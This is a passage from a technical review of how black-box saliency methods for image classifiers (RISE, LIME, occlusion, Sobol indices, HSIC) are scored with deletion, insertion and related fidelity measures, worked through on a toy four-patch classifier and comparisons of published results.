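Among the 24 possible orders, the lowest deletion score is 0.45 and the highest insertion score is 0.75, but no order achieves both. The output collapses only when both parts of the cow are gone, so the best order for deletion removes them one after the other. For insertion, once one part of the cow (A) is visible, the other (B) adds nothing, so the best next patch is the grass.

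The insertion score also does not depend on what comes after that. The order A, C, D, B ranks the cow's flank below the sky and still gets an insertion score of 0.75, though its deletion score is poor, at 0.70.

The deletion and insertion scores disagree here because A and B are redundant. Researchers often attribute such disagreement to the masked photographs being unlike anything in the training data, but that cannot be the reason here, because hiding a patch from this classifier only removes it. Searches by Shitole and colleagues and by Chockler and colleagues suggest that a sizeable share of ordinary photographs contain redundant evidence of this kind.

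A random ranking of the four patches scores 0.625 on both deletion and insertion, averaged over all 24 possible orders. RISE and Shapley values rank the patches A, B, C, D and so score 0.45 on deletion and 0.70 on insertion, clearly better than chance on both. Occlusion ranks the grass first and gives the other three patches a score of zero, so the software has to break the tie. Averaged over all the ways to break it, occlusion scores 0.60 on both metrics, which is slightly better than chance on deletion and slightly worse on insertion.

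Ties also occur in practice. LIME limits the number of nonzero coefficients, so all the remaining pixels tie, and the explanation does not determine the order in which the program removes them.

### What the scores showed for RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on the ImageNet validation images, explaining the most probable class for each one. Of the four methods, only Grad-CAM is white-box.

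| Score | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ResNet50 | 0.1076 | 0.1217 | 0.1232 | 0.1421 |
| Deletion, VGG16 | 0.0980 | 0.1014 | 0.1087 | 0.1158 |
| Insertion, ResNet50 | 0.7267 | 0.6940 | 0.6766 | 0.6618 |
| Insertion, VGG16 | 0.6663 | 0.6167 | 0.6149 | 0.5917 |

RISE had the best score in every row, which was surprising for a method that has no access to the network's internals. The size of its lead varied, though. On VGG16, its deletion score was only 0.0034 better than LIME's, and the standard deviation over three runs of RISE was 0.0025. That deviation reflects the randomness of the masks, not the differences between photographs. RISE also had the advantage of many more queries than LIME. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so we can't tell how much of each score is due to the explanation.

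Petsiuk and colleagues write that the values are better for ResNet50, as expected of the better classifier. This is true of insertion, but all four methods have better (lower) deletion scores on VGG16.

A likely explanation is that the deletion curve starts at the classifier's confidence in the whole photograph. For the same order of patches, a less confident classifier's deletion curve starts lower and has a smaller area under it, and its insertion curve ends lower. If every output of the four-patch classifier were halved, the order A, B, C, D would be no better or worse, but its deletion score would improve from 0.45 to 0.225 and its insertion score would fall from 0.70 to 0.35. *Analyzing Classifiers* partly avoids this because its formula subtracts each output from f(x). Within one network and one set of images, the starting confidence is the same for every method and doesn't affect how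 the methods rank, but it can easily make comparisons across networks misleading.

Petsiuk and colleagues objected to comparing maps with hand-drawn boxes, but they still reported results for the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map falls inside the box. RISE did best on VGG16, but on ResNet50 it was slightly behind CAM, a white-box forerunner of Grad-CAM. On one dataset, RISE scored 88.9% and CAM 90.6%.

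### Insertion as removal in reverse

If both scores use the same baseline, insertion starts from the image that deletion ends with. After k steps of insertion, the k highest-ranked regions are visible. Removing regions from the whole image, lowest-ranked first, produces the same images in reverse order. The insertion curve is therefore the least-important-first removal curve read backwards, and the area under both curves is the same.

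The four-patch classifier's score starts at 0.9 and becomes 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 as patches D, C, B and A are removed in turn. These five values are the insertion curve for the order A, B, C, D read from right to left, and the area under it is again 0.70. Deletion measures how quickly the score falls when the highest-ranked patches are removed first, while insertion measures how well it holds up when the lowest-ranked patches are removed first. Neither measure determines the other. The orders A, C, B, D and A, C, D, B have the same insertion score, but their deletion scores are 0.55 and 0.70.

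Møller and colleagues give a simpler relation, in which the insertion score equals 1 minus the deletion score when both use the same baseline. This can't be right for the usual deletion score, because the two scores add up to 1.15 for the order A, B, C, D and to 1.30 for A, C, B, D.

The discrepancy seems to come from their definition of the deletion curve. The text describes removing features in order of decreasing relevance, but the formula keeps the d − i highest-ranked of the d features visible at step i, so the least important go first. The formula also uses 1 minus the output. With this curve the identity holds, apart from a small end-point term that vanishes when there are many steps, but it then means only that insertion is the reverse of removing the least important features first.

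This may only be a slip in the notation, and it doesn't by itself cast doubt on the paper's measurements. But it does affect one argument, in which Møller and colleagues use the identity to apply their reasoning about the best ranking for insertion to deletion as well. On the four-patch classifier, no ranking is best for both.

In their experiments, they subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and report only the difference. When both scores use the same baseline, this difference is the area between the two removal curves, least important first and most important first. It is 0.25 for A, B, C, D and 0.20 for A, C, B, D. This resolves the conflict, but only by giving both scores the same weight, which faithfulness does not require. If insertion scores vary more between methods than deletion scores do, the insertion score will largely determine the result.

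### Sharp maps and spread-out maps

On real networks, deletion and insertion scores can favor different methods. Novello and colleagues, who developed the HSIC method, compared it with RISE on ResNet50. HSIC had the better deletion score (0.105 against 0.114), and RISE had the better insertion score (0.554 against 0.481). The same happened on the three other networks they tested. They noticed that HSIC's maps concentrate high scores in a small area, while RISE's are much more spread out.

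Their explanation is that deletion starts from the complete photograph and rewards a fast drop in the class probability, so a map scores well if it ranks the few most important regions first. Insertion starts from an almost empty image, where the most important region alone may not be enough to raise the probability much. A spread-out map adds secondary evidence sooner, so the probability rises faster.

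Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, especially on which pixels come early, so blurring a map doesn't change either score if the order stays the same. For the four-patch classifier, the best deletion order stays on the animal, while the best insertion order moves to the grass after the first part of the animal.

Novello and colleagues also varied the sharpness of their own method by changing the grid size. For MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, they averaged 27 runs over 1,000 photographs. With a 6 by 6 grid, the insertion score was 0.402 and the deletion score 0.097. With a 10 by 10 grid, insertion worsened to 0.340, while deletion improved to 0.090. A finer grid also makes individual cells' scores noisier, which may explain some of the loss on insertion but can't explain the better deletion score, since noise should make both worse.

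The two scores also rank other methods differently. The same paper's ResNet50 results cover eleven methods, counting only the more accurate version of HSIC, and the rank correlation between their deletion and insertion scores is about 0.41. The Sobol method ranks third on deletion and ninth on insertion, while LIME ranks last on deletion and sixth on insertion. If a paper reports only one of the scores, its choice of score can therefore considerably change which methods look good.

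Novello and colleagues prefer deletion. They argue that its early steps, which decide most of the score, use images close to the original, whereas insertion starts far from it, at an arbitrary black image. This is reasonable as long as an image with a few blacked-out patches counts as close to the original for the classifier. Someone who wants to know which part of the image is enough for the prediction still has good reason to prefer insertion, because deletion doesn't measure that.

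### Other measures of fidelity

Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the scores in a map. Several other measures also use the sizes of the scores. For a set u of hidden regions, most of these measures compare the drop in the classifier's output, f(x) − f(x with u hidden), with the drop that the map predicts, which is the sum of its scores over u.

µFidelity draws many random sets of the same size and calculates the correlation between predicted and actual drops:

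µFidelity = Corr_u ( Σ_{i in u} φᵢ , f(x) − f(x with u hidden) )

Here φᵢ is the map's score for region i. A value of 1 means the map perfectly predicts, up to scale, which sets do more damage. Novello and colleagues used sets of 20% of the variables. The best average on ResNet50 was only 0.23, and they estimated that the variance of the estimates was typically about 20%. The measure therefore distinguishes poorly between methods, and its low values suggest that adding up scores is a crude way to predict what a large network will do.

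Sensitivity-n is stricter, requiring a map's predicted drop to equal the actual drop for every set of n regions. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2024) credits the property to Ancona and colleagues. On the four-patch classifier, the occlusion scores (0, 0, 0.2, 0) satisfy it for n = 1, and the Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0) satisfy it for n = 4. No map can satisfy it for every n on this classifier, because the effect of hiding A depends on whether B is visible. Researchers therefore usually calculate the correlation between predicted and actual drops for a range of set sizes. µFidelity is the same correlation at a single size.

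Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops, so 0 is perfect. Unlike a correlation, it depends on the scale of the scores. RISE ranks the four patches in the same order as Shapley values do, but its raw scores lie between 0.65 and 0.8. With pairs of patches, its infidelity is about 1.7, compared with 0.06 for Shapley values.

The choice of measure, and of the size of the hidden sets, decides which map looks better on the four-patch classifier:

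| Measure | Better | Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | lower | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Insertion | higher | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| µFidelity, one patch hidden | higher | 0 | 1 |
| µFidelity, two patches hidden | higher | 0.71 | 0 |
| Infidelity, one patch hidden | lower | 0.045 | 0 |
| Infidelity, two patches hidden | lower | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With one patch hidden, occlusion is perfect by construction because its scores are the drops from hiding each patch. With two patches hidden, µFidelity strongly favours Shapley values, while infidelity is a tie. Shapley values are wrong by 0.3 for four of the six pairs, while occlusion is wrong only for A with B, by 0.6. Whether several small errors are worse than one large error depends on what the map is for.

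Average drop works differently. It multiplies the photograph by the map, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright. It then measures how much confidence the classifier loses:

average drop = mean over images of max(0, f(x) − f(highlighted x)) / f(x)

A low drop is better, because it means the highlighted parts are enough for the prediction. Yoshikawa and Iwata list it with the increase rate, the share of images for which the probability rises. On the four-patch classifier, a map that keeps only the two parts of the cow has a drop of 22%, and one that keeps a single part of the cow and the grass has no drop. A map that highlights the whole image also has no drop, so the measure is of little use unless one also limits how much the map may highlight.

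The names of these measures are also confusing, because papers define "faithfulness" differently. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) use it for the correlation between the features' scores and the effect of removing the features one after another. Møller and colleagues define it as a map's insertion score minus its deletion score.

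Bodria and colleagues also describe a test called monotonicity, which adds features in order of increasing importance and checks whether performance rises throughout. Any ranking of the four patches passes, even the worst, because uncovering a patch never lowers that classifier's output.

### Scores from different papers

RISE's insertion score on ResNet50 is 0.727 in the paper by Petsiuk and colleagues and 0.554 in the one by Novello and colleagues. The method, the name of the network and the name of the score are the same, but the papers differ in several other ways:

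| | Petsiuk and colleagues | Novello and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | PyTorch version | Keras version |
| Photographs | ImageNet validation set | 1,000 from the same set |
| Fill for deletion | constant | black |
| Start of insertion | blurred photograph | black |
| Masks for RISE | 8,000 | not stated |
| RISE: deletion, insertion | 0.108, 0.727 | 0.114, 0.554 |
| LIME: deletion, insertion | 0.122, 0.694 | 0.186, 0.472 |

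RISE's lower insertion score is probably due mainly to the image from which insertion starts. A blurred photograph already contains some information about the object, and Petsiuk and colleagues had found that starting from one raised every method's insertion score. The two deletion scores for RISE, which use similar fills, differ by only 0.006. The sample of photographs matters much less than the starting image, since the error on 1,000 photographs is about 0.01. This explanation is an inference, because neither paper changed one setting at a time.

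LIME's results show that the fill isn't the only cause, because its deletion score differs greatly as well. On VGG16 it is 0.101 in the comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues and 0.258 in the one by Novello and colleagues. LIME ranks second on deletion for both networks in the first comparison, ahead of Grad-CAM, and last for both in the second. So the ranking of methods can differ between papers, as well as the scores. Simple mistakes can also change the ranking when scores are this close. The main results of Novello and colleagues give Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, a deletion score of 0.125 on VGG16, but their appendix gives 0.105, which would put it slightly ahead of RISE at 0.106.

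Yoshikawa and Iwata suggest filling deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images, and they mention studies that stop the curve after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Stopping early can change which ranking is best. On the four-patch classifier, the order A, B, C, D has a better (lower) deletion score than C, A, B, D, at 0.45 against 0.50. If the test stops after two patches, both score 0.75. If it stops after one, C, A, B, D, which begins with grass, does better, at 0.80 against 0.90, because removing a single patch of the cow doesn't change the classifier's output.

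How the area is calculated also affects the scores when there are few steps. Yoshikawa and Iwata's formulas average the outputs after each step, excluding the starting image. For the order A, B, C, D, this gives a deletion score of 0.35 instead of 0.45 and an insertion score of 0.80 instead of 0.70. Each score changes by the difference between the curve's first and last values, divided by twice the number of steps. With 49 steps and the same first and last values, the change would be about 0.008, which is more than half of RISE's lead over LIME on ResNet50 deletion.

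The scores also depend on the classifier as well as the explanation method. Yoshikawa and Iwata kept the explanation methods fixed and retrained the classifiers with the two scores added to the training objective. The same methods then had better deletion and insertion scores, while the classifiers' accuracy stayed similar. A method can therefore score differently on two ResNet50 models that were trained differently.

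Readers who compare scores across papers can even rank two methods in the wrong order. When Møller and colleagues ran RISE and Ra-NEM, their trained explainer, on the same version of ResNet50 and the same photographs, Ra-NEM scored higher. Yet RISE seems slightly ahead in the separately published ResNet50 results, where its insertion score minus its deletion score is 0.619, against 0.607 for Ra-NEM with the same two kinds of fill.

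## Fewer queries through sensitivity analysis: Sobol and HSIC, 2021 to 2022

RISE needs thousands of queries because its average over random masks is noisy. Two later methods use fewer by borrowing from sensitivity analysis, the branch of statistics that studies which uncertain inputs cause most of the variation in a model's output. Physicists and economists apply it to simulations that may be slow to run, so its estimators have to work with few runs. For an image classifier, the uncertain inputs are the cells of the mask, and the output is the class probability.

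### Dividing the variance among regions

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) scores each image region by its Sobol index, a measure Ilya Sobol proposed in 1993. Hiding regions at random makes the class probability vary, and Sobol indices divide the variance of that probability among single regions and groups of regions.

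To do this, one writes the output as a sum:

f = f₀ + Σ fᵢ + Σ fᵢⱼ + …

Here f₀ is the average output over all masks. The term fᵢ is how much that average changes when we fix whether region i is visible. The term fᵢⱼ is the change from fixing both i and j, beyond their separate effects fᵢ and fⱼ. Larger groups have similar terms. If the program hides each region independently, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of the output. The Sobol index of a term is its variance divided by that total.

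For the four-patch classifier, f = 0.1 + 0.6 max(A, B) + 0.2 C, suppose each patch is visible with probability 0.5. The average output is 0.65. It rises to 0.8 when A is visible and falls to 0.5 when A is hidden, a swing of 0.15 either way, which has a variance of 0.0225. The total variance is 0.0775, and it divides as follows:

| Term | Variance | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.0225 | 0.29 |
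| B alone | 0.0225 | 0.29 |
| C alone | 0.0100 | 0.13 |
| A and B jointly | 0.0225 | 0.29 |
| D, and all other groups | 0 | 0 |

The index of a single patch is called its first-order index, which is 0.29 for A, 0.29 for B, 0.13 for C and 0 for D. A patch's total index is the sum of the indices of every term it takes part in, which gives 0.58, 0.58, 0.13 and 0. The total indices add up to more than 1 because the joint term counts for both A and B. Fel and colleagues use the total index as the attribution map. The gap between the two indices shows how much a region's effect depends on other regions.

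One can also calculate the total index without listing the terms, by holding all the other regions fixed, letting only region i vary, and averaging the variance that remains:

total indexᵢ = E[ Var(f | all regions except i) ] / Var(f)

When B is hidden, A changes the output by 0.6, which gives a variance of 0.09. A has no effect when B is visible, so the variance there is zero. The average of the two is 0.045, and dividing it by 0.0775 gives A a total index of 0.58. Occlusion gave A a score of zero because it hid A only while B was visible, whereas the total index covers both situations.

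An index is a share of variance, so it has no sign. If grass lowered the output by 0.2 instead of raising it, its index would still be 0.13. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a signed variant, which multiplies the total index by the sign of the drop that occlusion measures. This variant shares occlusion's weakness with redundant regions. On the four-patch classifier, hiding A alone changes nothing, so both the sign and A's signed score are zero. In a real network the drop is rarely exactly zero, but for a redundant region it may be so small that its sign is almost arbitrary.

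### The Jansen estimator and its cost

The obvious way to estimate a total index uses two nested loops: pick a setting for the other regions, vary region i many times, then repeat with a new setting. The estimator that Michiel Jansen published in 1999 needs only two values of region i for each setting. The expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance, so half the squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the variance. The procedure has four steps:

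1. Draw two independent sets of N masks, P and Q.
2. For each region i, make a copy of P in which only region i takes its values from Q. Call this copy Pᵢ.
3. Query the classifier on all the masks.
4. For each region, take half the mean squared difference between the outputs for P and Pᵢ, and divide by V, the variance of the outputs for P.

total indexᵢ ≈ (1/2N) · Σⱼ [ f(P, mask j) − f(Pᵢ, mask j) ]² / V

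The sets P and Q require N queries each, as does each of the d copies, so the total is N(d + 2). Fel and colleagues use an 11 by 11 grid (d = 121) and N = 32, which gives 32 × 123 = 3,936 queries. The estimate of the total index doesn't use the outputs for Q, which are needed only for first-order indices, so a program could skip those 32 queries.

The estimator is exact for regions that have no effect. On the four-patch classifier, changing the sky (D) never changes the output, so its index is 0 with any number of masks, whereas RISE gives the sky a different score in each run. However, each region's score depends on only N pairs of outputs. A pair helps measure the effect of the cow's head (A) only if A differs between the two masks and B is hidden, which is true of a quarter of the pairs when coin flips decide which patches to hide. With N = 32, that leaves about eight useful pairs. With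 N = 4, 32% of runs have no useful pair, and the cow's head then scores 0, like the sky.

Jansen's formula was a conventional choice. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, randomly varied the test function, the number of inputs, the number of model runs and other settings so that the result would not depend on a single benchmark. Jansen's estimator was among the most accurate at both ranking the inputs and estimating the indices. The sensitivity analysis package described in *sensobol* (2021) uses it by default for total indices, with the same design of two sets and mixed copies.

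Fel and colleagues also replaced ordinary random masks with quasi-random ones, generated from a low-discrepancy sequence. Ordinary random points form clusters and leave gaps. A low-discrepancy sequence spreads points more evenly, so averages converge faster if the function is smooth enough. Mask values can be anything between 0 and 1, so most regions are dimmed towards the baseline instead of hidden completely.

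In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models*, Fel (2024) credits quasi-random sequences with halving the computing time. The experiments don't establish this, because they compare the whole method with RISE and include no test of Jansen's estimator with ordinary random masks. It is also unclear how evenly 32 points can fill a 121-dimensional space.

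### Deletion scores for the Sobol method

Fel and colleagues tested the Sobol method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and four convolutional networks, including EfficientNet. RISE used 8,000 queries per map, about twice as many. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. The random row gives the scores for removing pixels in random order.

| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
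|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Integrated Gradients (white-box) | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Grad-CAM (white-box) | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.122 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Sobol, total | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Sobol, signed | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
| Sobol, first-order | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |

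The total index beat RISE on all four networks with half the queries, although its lead on ResNet50V2 was only 0.006. The index also came close to Integrated Gradients. RISE was far ahead on insertion, scoring 0.546 against 0.370 on ResNet50V2. Fel and colleagues put the insertion results in an appendix because they consider deletion more relevant.

On EfficientNet, random removal scores 0.124, better than Grad-CAM and two of the Sobol variants. This probably doesn't mean those maps are worse than a random ranking, because removing single pixels at random speckles the whole image, which may confuse a network faster than removing solid patches of the same total area. Removing patches in random order would be a fairer baseline for methods that work on a grid.

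The paper also shows how the deletion score on ResNet50V2 depends on the number of queries:

| Queries | 492 | 984 | 1,476 | 1,968 | 2,460 | 3,936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks per set (N) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 32 |
| Deletion | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.121 |

The score stops improving at about 2,460 queries, so by this measure more than a third of the default budget is unnecessary. Fel and colleagues call the result with 492 queries competitive, which is generous. Its score of 0.151 is worse than those of RISE, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, though it keeps about three quarters of the method's advantage over random removal. The result with 1,968 queries is more useful, because the method still scores slightly better than RISE with a quarter of RISE's budget.

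The first-order row is meant to show that interactions matter. The total index does better on ResNet50V2, scoring 0.121 against 0.170 for the first-order index, with similar gaps elsewhere. But the first-order estimate is less precise. The program estimates the total index by comparing masks that differ in one region. For the first-order index, it compares masks that agree in one region and differ everywhere else, so the effects of all the other regions add noise.

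With four patches, grass should score 0.13 above sky on either index. With N = 32 and coin-flip masks, the standard error of that difference is about 0.02 for the total index and 0.12 for the first-order index. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) mentions a different formula that is known to be accurate for small first-order indices, but Fel and colleagues used Jansen's formula for both. Noise may therefore explain some of the first-order index's poor result.

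### Why occlusion scored worse than random removal

In this comparison, occlusion has a deletion score of 0.350 on ResNet50V2, which is worse than the 0.235 for random removal. On the other three networks, its score is more than twice the random score. A weak method should do about as well as chance, and Petsiuk and colleagues had found occlusion only slightly behind LIME and Grad-CAM.

Occlusion's ranking contains information about the classifier, but it seems to be reversed. If deletion and insertion use the same baseline, an uninformative ranking has the same score on both on average, because reversing a random order gives another random order. The random row fits this, with 0.235 for deletion and 0.233 for insertion, but occlusion has 0.350 for deletion and 0.154 for insertion. Fel and colleagues criticise occlusion for ignoring joint effects, but that can't explain these scores.

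Reversing a ranking swaps its deletion and insertion scores. With its ranking reversed, occlusion would have a deletion score of 0.154 and an insertion score of 0.350 on ResNet50V2, and 0.115 and 0.357 on VGG16, which are unremarkable compared with the other methods' scores. The most likely cause of the reported scores is a flipped sign in the experiment. The paper's appendix gives the usual formula, the original output minus the output with the window covered, as does deel-ai's *Occlusion sensitivity*, a documentation page for the software library Xplique. But the main text describes occlusion as assigning the prediction score itself to the covered pixels. On that kind of map, low values mark the important regions, as they did for Zeiler and Fergus, so a program that removes the highest values first would start with the least important regions.

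This is an inference, and neither the paper nor the thesis mentions an error, but other results are consistent with it. Fel reprints the 0.350 but also reports a pointing-game accuracy of 35.6% for occlusion, against 27.8% for always choosing the centre of the picture. It would be hard to reach 35.6% with an inverted map. When Fel and colleagues removed words from film reviews instead of pixels from photographs, occlusion had the best deletion score of all the methods. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) found that occlusion did very well on insertion over the whole ImageNet validation set.

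If the sign was wrong, the correction matters most on VGG16, where Occlusion (0.115) would be ahead of RISE (0.121) with roughly 120 queries instead of 8,000. On the other three networks, Occlusion would still be behind both RISE and the total Sobol index.

### HSIC

The Sobol method needs a separate batch of masks for every patch. Novello and colleagues avoid this with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. If the output has the same distribution whether a patch is visible or hidden, the patch gets a score of zero.

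The general formula uses two kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two values are. Let m be the state of one patch (visible or hidden) and y the output, and let m′ and y′ come from a second, independent mask. Then

HSIC = E[ k(m, m′) · l(y, y′) ] + E[ k(m, m′) ] · E[ l(y, y′) ] − 2 E[ k̄(m) · l̄(y) ]

where k̄(m) is the average of k(m, m′) over m′, and l̄(y) is the average of l(y, y′) over y′.

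Novello and colleagues hide each patch with probability 0.5 and, apart from a constant that has no effect, set k to ½ if the patch is in the same state in both masks and to −½ if it isn't. The average of k is then zero whatever m is, so the last two terms vanish. What remains is

HSIC = ⅛ · [ L(visible, visible) + L(hidden, hidden) − 2 L(visible, hidden) ]

where L is the average similarity of two outputs from the groups named in the brackets. If the patch makes no difference, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. If it does, outputs from different groups are less alike than outputs from the same group. For l they use a bell-shaped curve, exp(−(y − y′)²/2σ²), with the median output as the width σ.

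The median output of the four-patch classifier is 0.7. For A, the three averages are 0.980, 0.834 and 0.834, so HSIC is 0.018. For C, they are 0.885, 0.885 and 0.857, so HSIC is 0.007. B scores the same as A, and D scores 0. HSIC ranks the patches in the same order as RISE, Shapley values and total Sobol indices.

HSIC uses the same set of masks for every patch. The program queries the network with p masks, splits the outputs by whether patch 1 was visible or hidden, then splits the same outputs again for each other patch. For an error of order 1/√p, HSIC needs p queries, while the Sobol method needs p(d + 2), where d is the number of patches. On a 7 by 7 grid, the Sobol method therefore needs 51 times as many queries, but the formula leaves out the constants, and the saving in practice is smaller. Novello and colleagues use 764 queries for an "efficient" version and 1,536 for an "accurate"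 one. Comparing all pairs of outputs takes negligible time next to running the network.

HSIC is close to a first-order Sobol index. If the kernel is wide compared with the spread of the outputs, HSIC is roughly (difference in mean output)² / (8σ²), and a first-order index is proportional to the same squared difference. With a narrower kernel, HSIC also detects changes in the output distribution that don't affect the mean. Suppose the output is always 0.5 with a patch hidden, and 0.1 or 0.9 equally often with it visible. That patch has a first-order index of 0 but a positive HSIC.

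### Patches that matter only together

Because HSIC is computed for one patch at a time, it can miss patches that affect the output only in combination. Suppose patches A and B are each hidden independently half of the time, and a classifier returns 1 when exactly one of them is visible and 0 otherwise (exclusive-or). The output is 1 half of the time whether A is visible or hidden, so the HSIC of A is zero. The same is true of B, although nothing else influences the output. The first-order Sobol indices are also zero, but the total indices are both 1, because once either patch is fixed, the other determines the output.

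RISE and Shapley values can't distinguish A and B from an irrelevant patch here either. Novello and colleagues include a similar example in their appendix, with an added variable that switches the exclusive-or on and off. From 10,000 samples, the HSIC was about 0.018 for that variable and below 0.00001 for the two variables inside the exclusive-or.

An exact exclusive-or is improbable in a photograph, and HSIC is positive for ordinary redundancy, as in the four-patch classifier. The problem arises when a patch raises the output in some contexts and lowers it about as much in others. As Kelly and Chockler uncovered more pixels of one image, the classifier's label changed from ladybug to newt and back. This suggests that such reversals occur, but it doesn't show how often they balance out.

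Novello and colleagues therefore also score pairs of patches:

interaction(i, j) = HSIC(i and j together) − HSIC(i) − HSIC(j)

They prove that this subtraction completely removes the individual effects when used with coin-flip masks and the kernel above. With most kernels, it would leave traces of them. The formula gives a value for each of the 1,176 pairs of regions on a 7 by 7 grid, with no further queries, while the total Sobol index shows that a region takes part in interactions but not which regions it interacts with.

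In a photograph of a puma, the strongest interaction, between the left and right whiskers, scored 9.2, while the strongest single patch, at the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. In the three other pictures shown, the strongest pair scored between a third and six tenths as much as the strongest single patch. Novello and colleagues chose these pictures by hand because many images have no notable interactions. The largest of 1,176 noisy estimates will also tend to be too high.

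They compare the pair scores directly with the single-patch scores, but the two are on slightly different scales. On the four-patch classifier, the joint term for A and B has the same variance as the term for A alone, but the interaction score is 0.009, half of A's 0.018, because the kernel contributes another factor of ½ for each additional patch. If the estimates are right, the direct comparison therefore understates the importance of the puma's whiskers relative to its eye.

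### Scores and times for HSIC

Novello and colleagues compared HSIC with other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each cell gives the deletion score, then the insertion score. The times are averages for explaining one ResNet50 prediction.

| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.186, 0.472 | 0.258, 0.273 | 0.186, 0.223 | 0.148, 0.384 | 6.480 |
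| Kernel SHAP | 0.185, 0.480 | 0.165, 0.393 | 0.164, 0.367 | 0.149, 0.383 | 4.097 |
| RISE | 0.114, 0.554 | 0.106, 0.485 | 0.113, 0.439 | 0.115, 0.443 | 8.427 |
| Sobol | 0.121, 0.370 | 0.109, 0.313 | 0.104, 0.309 | 0.107, 0.331 | 5.254 |
| HSIC, 764 queries | 0.106, 0.470 | 0.100, 0.387 | 0.095, 0.357 | 0.094, 0.381 | 0.956 |
| HSIC, 1,536 queries | 0.105, 0.481 | 0.099, 0.395 | 0.094, 0.366 | 0.093, 0.392 | 1.668 |
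| Integrated Gradients | 0.138, 0.386 | 0.114, 0.276 | 0.078, 0.248 | 0.096, 0.258 | 1.024 |

HSIC has the best deletion score of the black-box methods on every network. With 764 queries, it is nearly nine times as fast as RISE, more than five times as fast as Sobol, and slightly faster than Integrated Gradients. Doubling the queries improves deletion by only 0.001. On insertion, RISE scores 0.05 to 0.09 higher than the more accurate version of HSIC across the four networks, a gap several times the error of about 0.01.

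The speed comes from making fewer queries, since HSIC and Sobol both take a little over a millisecond per query. Part of the gap between them is due to the grid, because the number of queries Sobol needs grows with the number of regions. On HSIC's 7 by 7 grid, Sobol with N = 15 would need 765 queries.

The paper states that HSIC beats all the white-box methods on deletion except on EfficientNet. But its results show a second exception on MobileNetV2, where SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scores slightly better than HSIC (0.088 against 0.093).

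HSIC's good deletion scores cast further doubt on the earlier evidence that interactions matter, because HSIC scores patches one at a time, much like the first-order Sobol index, which did badly in 2021. Novello and colleagues also tried a "total" version of HSIC that includes interactions and found no significant benefit. The simplest explanation for the first-order index's poor results is that it had too few useful comparisons, although the two papers also used different masks and grids.

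HSIC's advantage on deletion did not extend to object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects. On the detector YOLOv4, HSIC had the best insertion score (0.658, against 0.634 for the version of RISE made for detectors) but the worst deletion score (0.088 against 0.074). It took 34 seconds and 764 queries per image, against 155 seconds and 5,000 queries for RISE's detector version.

### Sobol scores from another test set

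All eight Sobol scores in the HSIC paper, four for deletion and four for insertion, match those in the 2021 paper to three decimal places. Two of RISE's insertion scores also match. The 2021 scores come from 2,000 photographs, but Novello and colleagues describe a test on 1,000. They report an error of 0.009 for Sobol's insertion scores, so a new run on different photographs would almost never reproduce all eight Sobol scores. Fel and Vigouroux worked on both papers, and the scores were almost certainly carried over, though the HSIC paper doesn't mention this and gives error bars for them.

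The number of photographs makes little difference, but other settings may have changed. The 2021 paper describes its fill as gray and the 2022 paper as black, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that deletion rankings are unstable under different fills. Between the two papers, RISE's deletion score fell from 0.127 to 0.114 on ResNet50 and from 0.121 to 0.106 on VGG16.

If Sobol's scores had changed by the same amounts, they would be 0.108 on ResNet50, just behind HSIC's 0.105, and 0.094 on VGG16, ahead of HSIC's 0.099. RISE also appears to overtake Sobol on these two networks between the papers, possibly only because one method was rerun and the other was not. HSIC's lead over Sobol is more secure on MobileNetV2, where RISE's score hardly changed. None of this affects the finding that HSIC needs fewer queries.

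### Convergence and faithfulness

Both papers also measured how quickly each method's map converges as the number of queries grows. Fel and colleagues used EfficientNet, 500 photographs and a 7 by 7 grid. For each method, they compared a reference map made with 10,000 queries to maps made with fewer. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE at 1,000 queries, and 0.97 and 0.73 at 7,000. Novello and colleagues repeated the test with 100 photographs and a 13,000-query reference, and HSIC converged much faster than Sobol or RISE.

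RISE's figures show that its reference map had not converged. Its maps from 7,000 and 10,000 queries have a correlation of only 0.73, so at least one of them is still noisy. Rank correlation also weights the order of unimportant cells as much as the order of important ones, and RISE's ranking of cells with no effect is random.

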